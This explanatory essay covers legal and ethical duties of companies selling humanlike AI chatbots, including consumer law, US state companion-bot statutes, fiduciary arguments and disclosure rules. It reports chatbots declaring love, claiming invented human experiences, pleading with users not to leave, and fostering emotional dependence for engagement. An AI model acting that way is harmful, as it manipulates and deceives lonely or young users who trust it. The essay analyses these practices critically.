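# What companies owe the users of humanlike AI: honesty, freedom from manipulation, and protection of the vulnerable

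## What humanlike AI products are and which consumer rules already apply

Humanlike AI products are chatbots and voice assistants that answer in ordinary language and present themselves, to varying degrees, as someone. They include companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI, which offer a continuing friendship or romance with an artificial character, and general assistants such as ChatGPT, which people use mostly for work, study and everyday questions. Almost all of them call themselves "I", many store what users told them in earlier conversations, and some declare affection. People respond to them partly as they would to another person, which raises the question of what the companies selling them owe their users. Consumer law already imposes some duties by forbidding sellers to deceive buyers or harm them unfairly, and since 2025 a growing number of US states have passed statutes specifically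 for chatbots.

### Anthropomorphic design

Anthropomorphism is attributing human qualities to things that are not human. Anthropomorphic design invites users to do this with an AI system and to treat it as a social being. In *Situating Vulnerability*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) identify four such design choices: the system speaks in the first person about its own states, names and mirrors the user's emotions, shows that it remembers earlier sessions, and presents what it does as care. They argue that none of these deceives anyone on its own, but that together they lead people to see the exchange as a relationship.

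*All Too Human?* (Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues, 2024) gives a longer list of nineteen features, ranging from plain pronouns to lines such as "I feel lonely when you're not around". The cues that matter most in current products are first-person speech, expressed emotion, memory, a persona (a name, a character, opinions, perhaps an invented past) and a realistic voice. Phone apps also message users before they have written anything, a cue the list leaves out. According to *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (2025), appearing to remember a particular user signals interest in that user, and a simple "we" can put person and program in the same group.

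Suppose someone writes that a job application has failed and asks what to do next. A plain answer might be, "Ask the employer for feedback. The CV could also open with results from your last post." With humanlike cues, the same advice becomes, "Oh no, I'm so sorry. I remember how hard you worked on this! Let's ask them for feedback, and then I'd love to go through your CV with you again." The next morning, the app sends a notification, "Been thinking about you. How are you feeling?" The warmer version also gives the user reasons to reply that have nothing to do with the CV.

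Akbulut and colleagues distinguish humanlike cues that a company chose, such as names, voices and typing indicators, from phrases that a model picks up from human writing. They cite an analysis in which about a fifth of the dialogues in common training sources contained claims that would sound humanlike coming from a machine, such as having cried at a film. A company could therefore argue that its product's manner is an accident of the training data. Public Citizen's *Chatbots Are Not People* argues that companies already pay to train abusive content out of their models and could do the same with fake emotions and anecdotes. This is a good answer, since developers do train most general assistants to deny being sentient. If a company knows about a trait and can reduce it, keeping the trait is a choice, wherever it came from. But companies can't remove every cue, because fluent language is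 itself humanlike and no chatbot can do without it.

People responded socially to computers long before language models existed. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a professor at MIT, built ELIZA, a simple program that turned users' typed statements back into questions. People became attached to it within minutes, and Weizenbaum wrote of "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people", a remark that Public Citizen quotes. In 1994 Clifford Nass, Jonathan Steuer and Ellen Tauber published experiments in which people were polite to a computer, rating its performance more kindly when it asked for the rating itself than when a different computer asked. Akbulut and colleagues stress that participants in these studies behaved socially while knowing that they were dealing with machines, so "delusional" was probably the wrong word.

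The usual psychological explanation, which Akbulut and colleagues take from Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo, is partly cognitive and partly motivational. People know more about humans than about anything else, so they draw on that knowledge first when something behaves a little like a human. They also want to predict how it will behave, and they want company, which may be why participants saw a robot as more human after experimenters reminded them of their loneliness. Later researchers have qualified the 1994 result. People seem to adjust how socially they behave to each device's cues, instead of treating all machines alike. This qualification matters more for companies' duties than the original finding does, because it means a company partly controls how strongly people respond.

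### Companions, assistants and the companies behind them

A companion chatbot's main product is a continuing social or emotional relationship, while a general assistant does tasks. But people often use all-purpose services like ChatGPT in companion-like ways, according to *A view from DC*, a commentary from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

Character.AI put its audience at about 20 million people a month in 2025, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put ChatGPT's at 800 million a week in October of that year. If only 3 percent of those ChatGPT users treated it as a companion, they would outnumber Character.AI's whole audience. Built In, a technology news site, reported a study in which 72 percent of teenagers had used AI companions and more than half talked to them regularly. Such figures depend heavily on what counts as a companion, and Built In's description includes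 ChatGPT when the conversation turns personal.

Companion apps earn their money mainly from subscriptions and from in-app purchases such as virtual gifts or clothes for an avatar. General assistants sell subscriptions to individuals and businesses, and OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026. Companies earn more from subscriptions when users stay longer, and more from advertising when they hold users' attention. With in-app purchases, a company can use the relationship itself to sell. The California statute text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) addresses this practice by requiring companies to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from asking a child for gifts or purchases as a condition of continuing the relationship.

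The company that sells a chatbot often did not train the model inside it. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the *New York Times* reporter Kevin Roose that it loved him. Microsoft was the provider, meaning the company that offered the product to users, but OpenAI had developed the underlying model. *Chatbot laws*, by the lawyers Eichen and Leong (2026), explains that state chatbot laws place their duties on the provider, which they generally call the operator, regardless of who made the model. This makes sense for most of what follows, because the provider usually decides on the persona, memory, notifications and price. It fits less well when a harmful behavior comes from the developer's training and the provider can only suppress it from outside the model.

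### The general law: deception, unfairness and the consumer's point of view

In the United States, section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive and unfair commercial practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, enforces it, and most states have similar statutes.

Under the agency's 1983 policy statement, deception has three elements. First, a statement, omission or practice must be likely to mislead. Second, the agency judges it from the position of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances or, if the seller targets a particular group such as children, a reasonable member of that group. Third, it must be material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer chooses or does. The agency does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

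A companion app that promises "nobody but you ever sees your chats" while its staff read samples would meet every element of deception. The promise is false, reasonable people would believe it, and it matters to anyone deciding whether to confide in the app. "I missed you" is a harder case, because an adult who knows that the app is software may be moved by the line without believing it, and then it is unclear what false belief the company has caused. In the 1994 experiments, people responded in much the same way, socially but without being mistaken about the facts. Deception law is strongest where users believe something false, and much of the influence of humanlike design does not depend on false beliefs.

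A practice can be unfair even if it creates no false belief, provided it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh that injury. FTC staff applied this test to chatbots in a blog post, warning that pronouns and emojis can make people trust a system more and that companies may be tempted to exploit this "unearned human trust". They added that a practice can break the law even if it does not harm every customer. The post is not legally binding, but it shows how the agency's lawyers were reading the statute.

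Each element gives a company something to contest:

- **Substantial injury.** Lost money and damage to health count. Purely emotional harm ordinarily does not, under the agency's policy statement of 1980. A case about self-harm therefore clears this element far more easily than a case about a user who has drifted away from friends.
- **Not reasonably avoidable.** The company will point out that users can close the app. That is a weak answer if they could not foresee the harm, or if the design works to keep them from leaving.
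- **Not outweighed by benefits.** Companion chatbots do help some people. Xu and colleagues cite research in which they gave isolated users meaningful support and, in documented cases, eased suicidal thoughts among students who had nobody else to talk to. But the test weighs a practice. A message pleading with the user not to log off needs benefits of its own, and cannot simply borrow those of the whole product.

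The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 sets similar rules. Its general clause covers a practice that falls short of professional diligence and materially distorts, or is likely to materially distort, the economic behaviour of the average consumer. The average consumer is a legal standard rather than a statistical average: someone reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect, taking social, cultural and linguistic factors into account. Critics have long complained that real consumers don't behave this way. The EU's Court of Justice partly accepted this criticism in the 2024 *Compass Banca* case, holding that the definition allows for the possibility that cognitive biases impair a person's decisions. That helps in applying the directive to humanlike design, since an attentive and well-informed adult can still respond socially to a machine.

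The directive makes a practice easier to challenge in two situations. The first is when a company directs a practice at a particular group. The practice is then judged by its effect on the average member of that group, so an app marketed to the recently bereaved is judged by its effect on the average recently bereaved person. The second can apply even if the company did not target vulnerable consumers. The practice must be likely to distort the behaviour only of a clearly identifiable group that is particularly susceptible because of mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity, and the trader must reasonably be expected to foresee this. Loneliness is not on that list. In its 2021 guidance, the European Commission treats the list as open and accepts that vulnerability can depend on context, but the guidance does not bind courts.

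### What the state chatbot laws cover

According to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), twelve US states had passed companion chatbot laws by 1 September 2026: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, New York, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington. California and New York have since each added a second law, for minors. All twelve states require identity disclosure and a crisis protocol, and most add protections for minors. The most important difference between the laws, according to Eichen and Leong, is which products they cover.

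The variation is easiest to see with a product such as a general assistant that remembers its users. Its provider markets it as a tool for work and study, but one user talks to it every night about a divorce.

California's definition probably covers our assistant. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) applies to systems that give adaptive, humanlike responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", for instance by showing anthropomorphic features and keeping up a relationship over several interactions, whether or not anyone intended them as companions. The statute exempts bots that businesses use only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance. Our assistant doesn't qualify for that exemption because it also talks about divorces. The statute also exempts video game characters that stay on the subject of the game and cannot discuss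 mental health, self-harm or sex, and stand-alone voice devices that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke emotion. Eichen and Leong (2026) conclude in *Adam's Law* that the definition is likely to capture some general-purpose chatbots. California's second statute, the Adam's Law they discuss, keeps the same definition but excludes colleges that offer a chatbot exclusively for educational use and employers that offer one exclusively to their own personnel.

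New York's first law would probably not cover the same assistant. The New York State Senate's *§ 1700. Definitions* (2025) defines an "AI companion" as a system designed to simulate a sustained human relationship. The system must retain information from earlier sessions, ask unprompted emotional questions, and keep up a dialogue on personal matters. An assistant that waits for the user to raise the divorce does not meet the second of these three requirements. The law also exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help, so the provider's own advertising can affect whether a product is covered. Washington's law is similarly based on a sustained humanlike relationship, according to National Law Review's *Washington State Passes AI Companion Chatbot Law* (2026). MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), a survey by a company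 that tracks legislation, describes this relationship-based approach as the general pattern, with exemptions for products whose main purpose is not companionship.

The laws in Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover publicly available services that primarily simulate human conversation, whether or not a relationship is involved. Tobey and colleagues put Connecticut in the same group. Our assistant would very likely fall under these laws. Gluck and Fryc (2026), in *Chatbot Definitional Approaches*, warn that a bare "simulates conversation" test, which appears in several bills, may also catch old customer-service tools that run on scripted decision trees. Exemptions therefore matter more where the definition is broad. According to Tobey and colleagues, every state except Hawaii has exemptions for business uses or other narrow functions.

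New York's second law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is the broadest. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) covers any generative AI system with a natural language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". It exempts a business's internal systems, but it exempts customer-service, research and productivity tools only if they cannot respond on other topics. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a lobbying memo on an earlier draft with the same wording, objected that this covers every generative AI tool with a text or voice interface.

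The objection is close to correct about the definition, but the definition is broad for a reason. A child can confide in any system that will talk about anything, however it is marketed. Because the definition excludes so little, the law relies mainly on its list of features that providers must keep away from minors. Many of those features are the familiar cues: apparent emotions, personal opinions, flattery, and the use of personal matters that the user mentioned more than twelve hours earlier. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, told the Associated Press that several categories are broad or undefined, which leaves open "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

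## Why makers of humanlike AI may owe users more than ordinary sellers do

The state chatbot laws give companies duties that most sellers don't have. The usual justification is that a company that gets people to trust its product as a friend or adviser should meet some of the standards people expect of friends and advisers. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, argues that humanlike design itself creates these responsibilities. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, develops the idea in more detail.

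### The argument from invited reliance

The argument has four premises:

1. The company builds in cues that invite trust.
2. Users respond by relying on the system and confiding in it.
3. The company knows this and profits from it.
4. Whoever invites such reliance and profits from it owes candour and loyalty to the people who rely.

If all four hold, the company owes its users candour and loyalty. Candour means telling users the facts they need to protect their own interests. Loyalty means not putting the company's interests, or a third party's, ahead of theirs. A car dealer must not lie about a car but, unlike a loyal adviser, he is free to hope that the customer picks the expensive one.

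Premise 1 doesn't cover every humanlike cue, since fluent language seems human whatever a company intends. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *The Code That Binds Us*, a paper largely from Google DeepMind, accept that users can become emotionally dependent on an assistant without its developers intending it. But the premise requires only that the company chose some of the cues. A company invites trust when it gives its product a name, a memory and a good-morning message, but hardly does so just because its model writes fluent English and says "I".

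Many users never take up the invitation, which is a problem for premise 2. They ask for a recipe, get it and leave. Reliance need not be emotional, though. Manzini and colleagues imagine a visually impaired person who doesn't sign up for a programme that helps people get around the city, because an AI assistant already does this. That person may feel nothing for the assistant and still be in serious trouble if the company withdraws it. But people rely in this way on anything that works well, including lifts and bank cards, so the example gives little support to an argument about humanlike cues. The argument therefore directly covers only the users who confide, for whom premise 2 is true. In practice a duty to them would affect everybody, because companies rarely train a separate model for users who become attached.

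Premise 3 contains two claims, and the one about knowledge is easier to defend. A user reading one exchange at a time can't see a change that takes months, but the company can find it in its aggregate data. Lange cites a large analysis of companion-chat logs that found some of these harmful patterns, and argues that a company that could look for them but doesn't is already at fault.

The truth of premise 3, the claim about profit, depends on what each company trains its system towards, which outsiders can rarely see. Erickson's claim that companies design current agents to maximise engagement is too sweeping. On a flat monthly subscription, a user who talks all night costs more to serve than one who asks a question a day, and the company gains only if the talking keeps that user subscribed. Lange is more careful and looks at what a company measures. Feedback on whether answers helped creates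 no conflict of interest. Satisfaction ratings are a flawed substitute because people may enjoy flattery, but relying on them is at first only a failure of competence. It becomes disloyal when the company knows about the flaw and leaves it alone because a fix would reduce engagement. Targets for retention or revenue create a conflict from the start.

The argument depends most on premise 4, which is false as it stands. Charming salespeople invite trust and profit from it without owing their customers loyalty. In the UK Supreme Court's *Hopcraft and another (Res) v Close Brothers Limited (App)* (2025), customers had bought cars on credit arranged by the dealers. The lenders paid the dealers commissions that the customers knew little or nothing about, and the customers argued that the dealers had owed them loyalty. The court disagreed, because a dealer who offers to find a loan is still visibly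 trying to sell a car and has not undertaken to put his own interests aside. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that the judges compared the dealer to a waiter recommending a wine and to a search engine. According to Skadden's *UK Supreme Court Clarifies Rules on Fiduciaries, Bribery and Disclosure* (2025), a customer's dependency and vulnerability don't create a duty of loyalty without a promise of loyalty. The legal scholar Clover Alcolea notes that the highest courts of Canada and Australia also refuse to treat vulnerability as enough.

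The premise is much more plausible if it is limited to those who, unlike the car dealers, lead people to expect someone acting on their behalf and profit from their reliance. On this version, they owe those people candour and loyalty, but fewer products are covered. A companion that says it only wants what is best for the user creates that expectation directly. A general assistant falls between the companion and the car dealers. Its users know that a company sells it, but they may have no idea what the company stands to gain from a particular answer.

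### Duties that don't depend on loyalty

One of the car buyers, Mr Johnson, still won under consumer credit law. His lender had paid the dealer a commission worth a quarter of the loan. The paperwork referred to a "select panel of lenders" but didn't disclose that this lender had a right of first refusal. Johnson hadn't read the documents, but the court doubted that a lender could expect an unsophisticated customer to read them. It found the relationship unfair and awarded him the commission with interest.

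The case is a reason not to turn to a duty of loyalty too quickly. Ordinary consumer protection can deal with hidden commercial ties and false impressions without anyone having to settle what a chatbot's warmth amounts to. But it lets a company put its own interests first as long as it doesn't mislead people or injure them unfairly.

The duty to make products safe depends even less on trust. A manufacturer has to make its product reasonably safe for the uses it can foresee, whatever buyers think of the manufacturer, and lonely people confiding in a chatbot is now a foreseeable use. Manzini and colleagues mention a New Zealand supermarket's AI meal planner that suggested a recipe producing chlorine gas, which was dangerous whether or not users felt any attachment to the planner. Humanlike cues can add to the danger, because people may follow bad advice more readily when it seems to come from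 a trusted friend. Families suing chatbot companies already rely on product liability. But product safety duties are concerned with injury, so they do little for a user who is manipulated for profit without being harmed.

### What a fiduciary owes

A fiduciary, such as a trustee, lawyer or company director, is someone who has undertaken to act for another person and therefore owes that person single-minded loyalty. Fiduciaries may not profit from their position or take on a conflict of interest unless the other person gives fully informed consent. Because the conflict is itself the wrong, the trustee in Lange's example who puts trust money into a venture she personally profits from has breached her duty even if the venture succeeds.

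Lange argues that AI companies give the necessary undertaking through design. An assistant that expresses attentiveness, constancy and concern presents itself as acting for the user, and small print to the contrary may not undo that. The undertaking is stronger if the system is built for companionship or sensitive advice, invites users to disclose a lot, and is meant for long-term use. A general assistant would meet this test once someone has used it for months and entrusted it with personal matters.

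Four duties follow. Loyalty forbids the company to put its interest in engagement ahead of the user's interests. Care requires it to monitor for harms that build up slowly. Candour requires it to be open with users at the start and whenever it makes a material change, including to a companion's personality. Erickson would also have an assistant disclose conflicts of interest in the conversation itself. If payday lenders fund the platform, for example, the assistant would disclose this when a user asks about small-business loans. Good faith limits the company's reasons for changing a product people have come to rely on.

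Lange also borrows a sequence of steps from fiduciary law for dealing with conflicts of interest. The company must eliminate a conflict if it can. If it can't, it must neutralise the conflict, for example by keeping the staff responsible for engagement targets out of training decisions and letting outsiders review those decisions. If that fails too, the company must stop the conflicted activity.

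Erickson rightly places the duty of loyalty on the companies, which answers the complaint that a tool can't be loyal. It is harder to show that a company has undertaken to put its users' interests first. After the car finance ruling, an English court would read the contract and ask whether the company had seemed to set its own interests aside. It might well treat a chatbot's concern as ordinary good service, like a waiter's friendliness. A company that advertised its companion as "always on your side" would face more legal risk. The account is most convincing as Lange offers it, as a standard for how companies organise themselves rather than a basis for individual lawsuits.

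Legislatures could impose such duties without waiting for the courts. *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (Richards and Hartzog, 2022) proposes one aimed at self-dealing by technology companies.

### Loyalty to users and to shareholders

The best-known objection predates today's chatbots. The legal scholar Jack Balkin had proposed treating companies that collect personal data as "information fiduciaries", and he developed the idea further in Balkin (2015). Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, replied that the directors of a company like Facebook already owe loyalty to its shareholders. They argued that the interests of users and shareholders often conflict, so a second duty of loyalty would leave directors deeply divided. They also saw no way for Facebook to put users first while its only paying customers were advertisers. Finally, they feared that a comforting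 label would replace stronger reforms, such as action against the company's market dominance.

Tuch (2021), in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, thinks the first of these points is wrong about corporate law. The big technology companies in this dispute are incorporated in Delaware, where directors must pursue profit within the law. If the law required a company to be loyal to its users, directors who deliberately ignored that duty would be at fault, however much money they made. Goldman Sachs and BlackRock often act as fiduciaries for clients while their directors owe loyalty to shareholders, and nobody regards this as impossible.

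Tuch has the better argument, but only for duties that are already law. It doesn't help a director who merely believes that the company owes users loyalty and must compete with a rival that believes otherwise. The point about business models also still holds, since Tuch concedes that strict duties could cut off some sources of income, though that might be a good thing. In *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020), Balkin likewise treats the new duties as compatible with those to shareholders, but expects them to transform how companies make money.

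Assistants fit the fiduciary model better than Facebook did in one respect, because they give individual advice and some users pay for it. Khan and Pozen observed that Facebook supplied access to a network, not the individual judgement that doctors and lawyers give. In another respect the fit is worse. Lange notes that a financial adviser's commission is separate from the advice, so a firm can keep the two apart. When a company trains a model to increase engagement, the conflict is in the advice itself and is hard to separate from it with current methods. This makes the example of Wall Street less reassuring than Tuch suggests.

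### Appropriate relationships

Manzini and colleagues avoid the question of legal status and ask what would make a relationship between a user and an assistant inappropriate. They take four values from human relationships:

- **Benefit.** A relationship whose burdens consistently outweigh its benefits is presumptively inappropriate. Companies should therefore test for harmful outputs before release and monitor afterwards, with users' consent.
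- **Flourishing.** People should be able to grow if they want to. An assistant that always agrees may please its user today and leave that user less able to cope with friends who don't.
- **Autonomy.** Companies should not design assistants to create emotional dependence, and should test for it even when they didn't intend it.
- **Care.** A company that lets people come to depend on its product takes on some responsibility for their needs, including when it withdraws the service.

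The last of these comes close to fiduciary duty. The paper does not apply professional duties directly, but it argues that the moral reasons behind them plausibly extend to developers whose assistants meet essential needs. This ground is the only one of the four that addresses how a relationship affects someone over years, even if nobody has lied, broken a promise or caused an injury. It is also the vaguest, because much of what the paper recommends is further research, and a company could sincerely endorse all four values and change very little.

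It also has difficulties of its own, since an assistant can't care about anyone if caring involves feeling, and some people want one because it isn't human. Manzini and colleagues raise both points themselves. They quote a Replika user who was glad that a robot came without family, children or friends to deal with: "I'm in control, and I can do what I want."

### Adults who choose an artificial friend

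A user of companion AI might object that the choice is nobody else's business, since adults can choose unsuitable friends, lovers and hobbies without supervision. Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys (2027), in *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots*, add that a companion can support autonomy by giving people connection and helping them develop their personalities, and that it would be a poor companion without some human-likeness. A company required to serve its users' best interests might decide that they should talk to its companion less.

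This is a good objection to any duty to discourage artificial friendship, but not to a duty of candour, since people can't choose well if the company hides what they are choosing. Whether it defeats a duty of loyalty depends on who decides what the user's interests are. Erickson gives the example of someone who asks for the best vape. A loyal assistant could answer and mention the risks, as a sensible adviser would, and refuse only egregious requests.

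Lange goes further in the user's favour and thinks that a company can breach good faith even when it is right about what is good for people. Suppose it decides that people would be better off with an assistant that resists their requests more often, announces the change, gives its reasons and accepts a drop in engagement. This can still be a breach, because users never authorised the company to reshape the assistant around its own idea of their good. Lange thinks the company should offer a setting instead, except where there are legal requirements or genuine safety reasons for the change. The account gives less protection to users' privacy, because a company that must watch for harm that develops slowly has to observe intimate conversations more closely. Lange acknowledges that this gives the company more power over users.

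Manzini and colleagues borrow three conditions for choice from medical ethics: a person must be capable of deciding, be free from others' control and know the relevant facts. Someone who can hardly bear to leave an AI companion may not be choosing freely to stay. That is a reason to protect users' ability to leave, but it doesn't justify deciding for adults whether they may start using a companion.

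### One assistant and four answers

Suppose a widower talks to a general assistant every morning. He began by asking about recipes and now talks about his knee, his savings and his late wife. He uses the free version, which next month will start showing advertisements chosen partly from what users talk about.

| Ground | What the company would have to do | What it could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer protection | Make the advertisements recognisable, and tell the truth about how it uses his conversations | Prefer its own interests to his, as any seller may |
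| Product safety | Check whether the change makes dangerous advice more likely, such as a supplement that reacts with his medicines | Show harmless advertisements to a man with nobody else to talk to |
| Fiduciary duty | Warn him in advance, get his informed consent, and keep advertising income from influencing the assistant's answers | Make a profit, or charge him for the service |
| Appropriate relationships | Test whether people like him are becoming dependent, and avoid design that encourages it | Carry advertisements that don't exploit his attachment |

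The largest difference is between consumer protection and fiduciary duty. A user can see from a clear label which words an advertiser paid for, but not that the company has a new reason to train the assistant to keep him talking, since longer conversations leave room for more advertisements. Under Lange's account, the company breaches its fiduciary duty if it lets that reason influence the training, even if the user never buys anything or comes to harm.

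It is less clear how much loyalty would require. If a company must eliminate every conflict that it can, and it could charge for the assistant instead, then it seems that it must drop the advertisements. Yet Lange also says that loyalty doesn't require a company to have no commercial interest, only to keep that interest from overriding the user's. Under the stricter reading, the widower could lose the assistant because he can't afford to pay for it. He might prefer the advertisements, and fiduciary law would let him accept them if he understood the arrangement. Tapping "OK" probably wouldn't be enough, particularly if the request came from the assistant he talks to every morning.

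## Telling users that they are talking to a machine

Identity disclosure means telling users that they are dealing with an AI. A company can show a notice at the start, repeat it during long sessions, have the chatbot answer truthfully when asked if it is human, or stop it from ever claiming to be human. A duty to answer truthfully helps only users who ask, while a ban on claiming to be human also covers a chatbot that mentions its childhood unprompted.

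A notice that the user is talking to a machine is easier to get right than a model's answer when the user asks whether it is human. The company writes the notice once, and the app displays it every time. The model generates a new answer each time, and training can make a truthful answer very likely but cannot guarantee it, particularly after a user has asked the model to play a human character.

### The European rule and its exception for the obvious

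Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people "are informed that they are interacting with an AI system". They must be told clearly and no later than the first interaction. According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 50*, the duty does not apply where it is "obvious" that the system is an AI to someone like the average consumer as understood in EU consumer law.

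The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed other parts of the Act that July, but *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary by the law firm COBALT, confirms that the date for Article 50 did not change. The only extension was for machine-readable marking of generated content, which systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to implement, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

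Before the duty took effect, Frei and Sparzynski (2025), in *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won’t Protect Users From AI Companions*, warned that the exception might exempt the products that matter most. ChatGPT could qualify because everybody knows it is AI, and so could a companion that the user had built. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) close most of this gap. They limit the exception to cases where an average member of the likely audience would have "almost no doubt left" that they are dealing with AI. A company can't rely on it if the system is open to the general public, including people, such as children, for whom this is less obvious. Coding tools available only to professional developers qualify, as do characters in a single-player video game if every player can tell that they are AI, but a lifelike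 robot pet doesn't.

This reading is stricter than the words of the Act. The average consumer is by definition not the most easily confused one, so a company could argue that no reasonably observant person mistakes ChatGPT for a human. The guidelines don't bind the courts, so a court could still accept this argument. But few companies are likely to make it when they could comply by putting a sentence at the top of the screen.

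The Commission does not accept a line in the terms and conditions, the word "assistant", or a general statement that a website uses AI as sufficient disclosure. One prominent notice is usually enough, but the Commission expects periodic reminders where users may become attached, as with AI companions, or may be in distress. It also expects a system to disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks or seems confused about it.

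### California, New York and Washington

American companion chatbot laws differ on which users a company must tell that they are talking to a machine. California's SB 243 requires a notice only if a reasonable person "would be misled to believe that the person is interacting with a human". An adult who downloads something advertised as an AI girlfriend may therefore never see one. An earlier version, described in a California State Assembly analysis, would have required notices for every user, at the start and during long sessions. Under the law as passed, only users the company knows to be minors must get the reminders, along with a suggestion to take a break. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) notes that the statute doesn't explain the reasonable-person test, and suggests that companies may want to disclose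 anyway, given the risk of lawsuits.

New York protects adults as well. The New York State Senate's *Section 1702* (2025), in force since 5 November 2025, requires companies to state, in speech or in writing, that the user "is not communicating with a human". It has no exception for users who already know this.

The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires companies to take "reasonable measures" to prevent a companion chatbot from claiming to be human, including when a user asks, and from generating anything else that conflicts with the notice. Tobey and colleagues note that several other states have such a rule only for minors.

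| Law | Notice at the start | Reminders | Claims to be human |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Yes, unless obvious | None in the Act; the Commission expects them for companions and other risky uses | No express ban; the Commission expects disclosure when a user asks |
| California, SB 243 | If a reasonable person would be misled; always for known minors | At least every three hours, for known minors | No express ban |
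| New York, section 1702 | Yes, though once a day is enough | At least every three hours | No express ban |
| Washington, HB 2225 | Yes | At least every three hours, or every hour for minors | Companies must take reasonable measures to prevent them |

A reminder every three hours reaches only users in very long sessions, so it misses people who talk to a companion often but for less time. Someone who talks to one for two hours every evening spends fourteen hours a week with it and never reaches the three-hour reminder. Mondaq's *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws* notes that New York's law doesn't define where one interaction ends and the next begins. If someone opens the app on and off all day, it's unclear whether that counts as one interaction or many.

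An earlier draft of Washington's ban, the Washington State Legislature's *SHB 2225*, ordered companies to "prohibit and prevent" chatbots' claims to be human, which no company could guarantee with a language model. The later wording, "reasonable measures", is more sensible but leaves room for dispute over what counts as reasonable. A company that had never tested how its chatbot responds when asked if it is human would have a weak case.

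The words about conflicting output may matter more than the ban itself. A support chatbot might tell an exhausted carer, "I have been in similar situations", and so claim a past that only a human could have without saying that it is human. *When AI Says "I have been in similar situations"* (2026) examines this kind of line.

### Users who know and bond anyway

Disclosure most helps users who mistakenly believe they are talking to a person. They may spend money, hold back a harsh reply or fall in love because of that belief, and one sentence telling them they are talking to a machine lets them reconsider.

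Whether a seller is a machine also matters to customers in ordinary purchases. Xueming Luo and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to sales calls from human workers or from a chatbot. The chatbot sold as much as proficient workers did when it didn't disclose what it was. Disclosure before the conversation cut purchases by about 80 percent, because customers then thought the chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic. This is good evidence that a chatbot's identity is material under US consumer law, but it also gives companies a strong commercial reason to hide that identity. It is less clear whether customers were better off for knowing, since the chatbot was equally competent either way.

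Supporters of reminders also hope to limit users' attachment to the AI. In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, the New York legislator Alex Bores says that people know they are using an AI but start to treat it like a human, and that a reminder "interrupts that process". The sales experiment can't support this claim, because the customers on the phone learned something new, while a Replika user who reads "this is an AI" for the fortieth time doesn't.

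There are good reasons to doubt that such reminders loosen attachment. *Feeling Machines* (Chavan, Cenaj and colleagues, 2025) calls disclosure a necessary first step but cites many cases in which fully aware users still became deeply attached. Frei and Sparzynski make the same objection and trace it back to ELIZA. One explanation comes from *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), which found that when users humanised a chatbot, the cues they noticed most were in the conversation itself, such as how well it flowed and how quickly replies arrived, while ideas about sentience or intelligence mattered less. A notice can correct a belief about what the system is, but it doesn't change those conversational cues.

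A one-line reminder every three hours that the user is talking to a machine also has to compete with everything else on the screen, and it is small by comparison. In *Generative Confidants* (2026), a diary and interview study of people who sought emotional support from AI, twelve participants received repeated messages about the system's availability, such as "I'm here whenever you need to talk, vent, plan". Several also said that the replies created a believable illusion of talking with a person.

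The trial in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to chat with Replika or play word games for three weeks. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the trial found no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships among its 183 participants. But those who wanted social connection humanised the chatbot more, and those who humanised it more reported larger effects on their dealings with other people. The trial didn't test notices, and its participants presumably knew that Replika was an app. The results suggest that people's responses to a chatbot depend partly on what they want from it, which a notice doesn't change.

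### Whether reminders can do harm

In *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky*, an opinion paper of February 2026, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that compulsory reminders may do more harm than good. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* explains that they fear reminders could deepen the distress of people who are already isolated. Someone with nobody else to talk to would be reminded, while confiding in the chatbot, that no person is listening.

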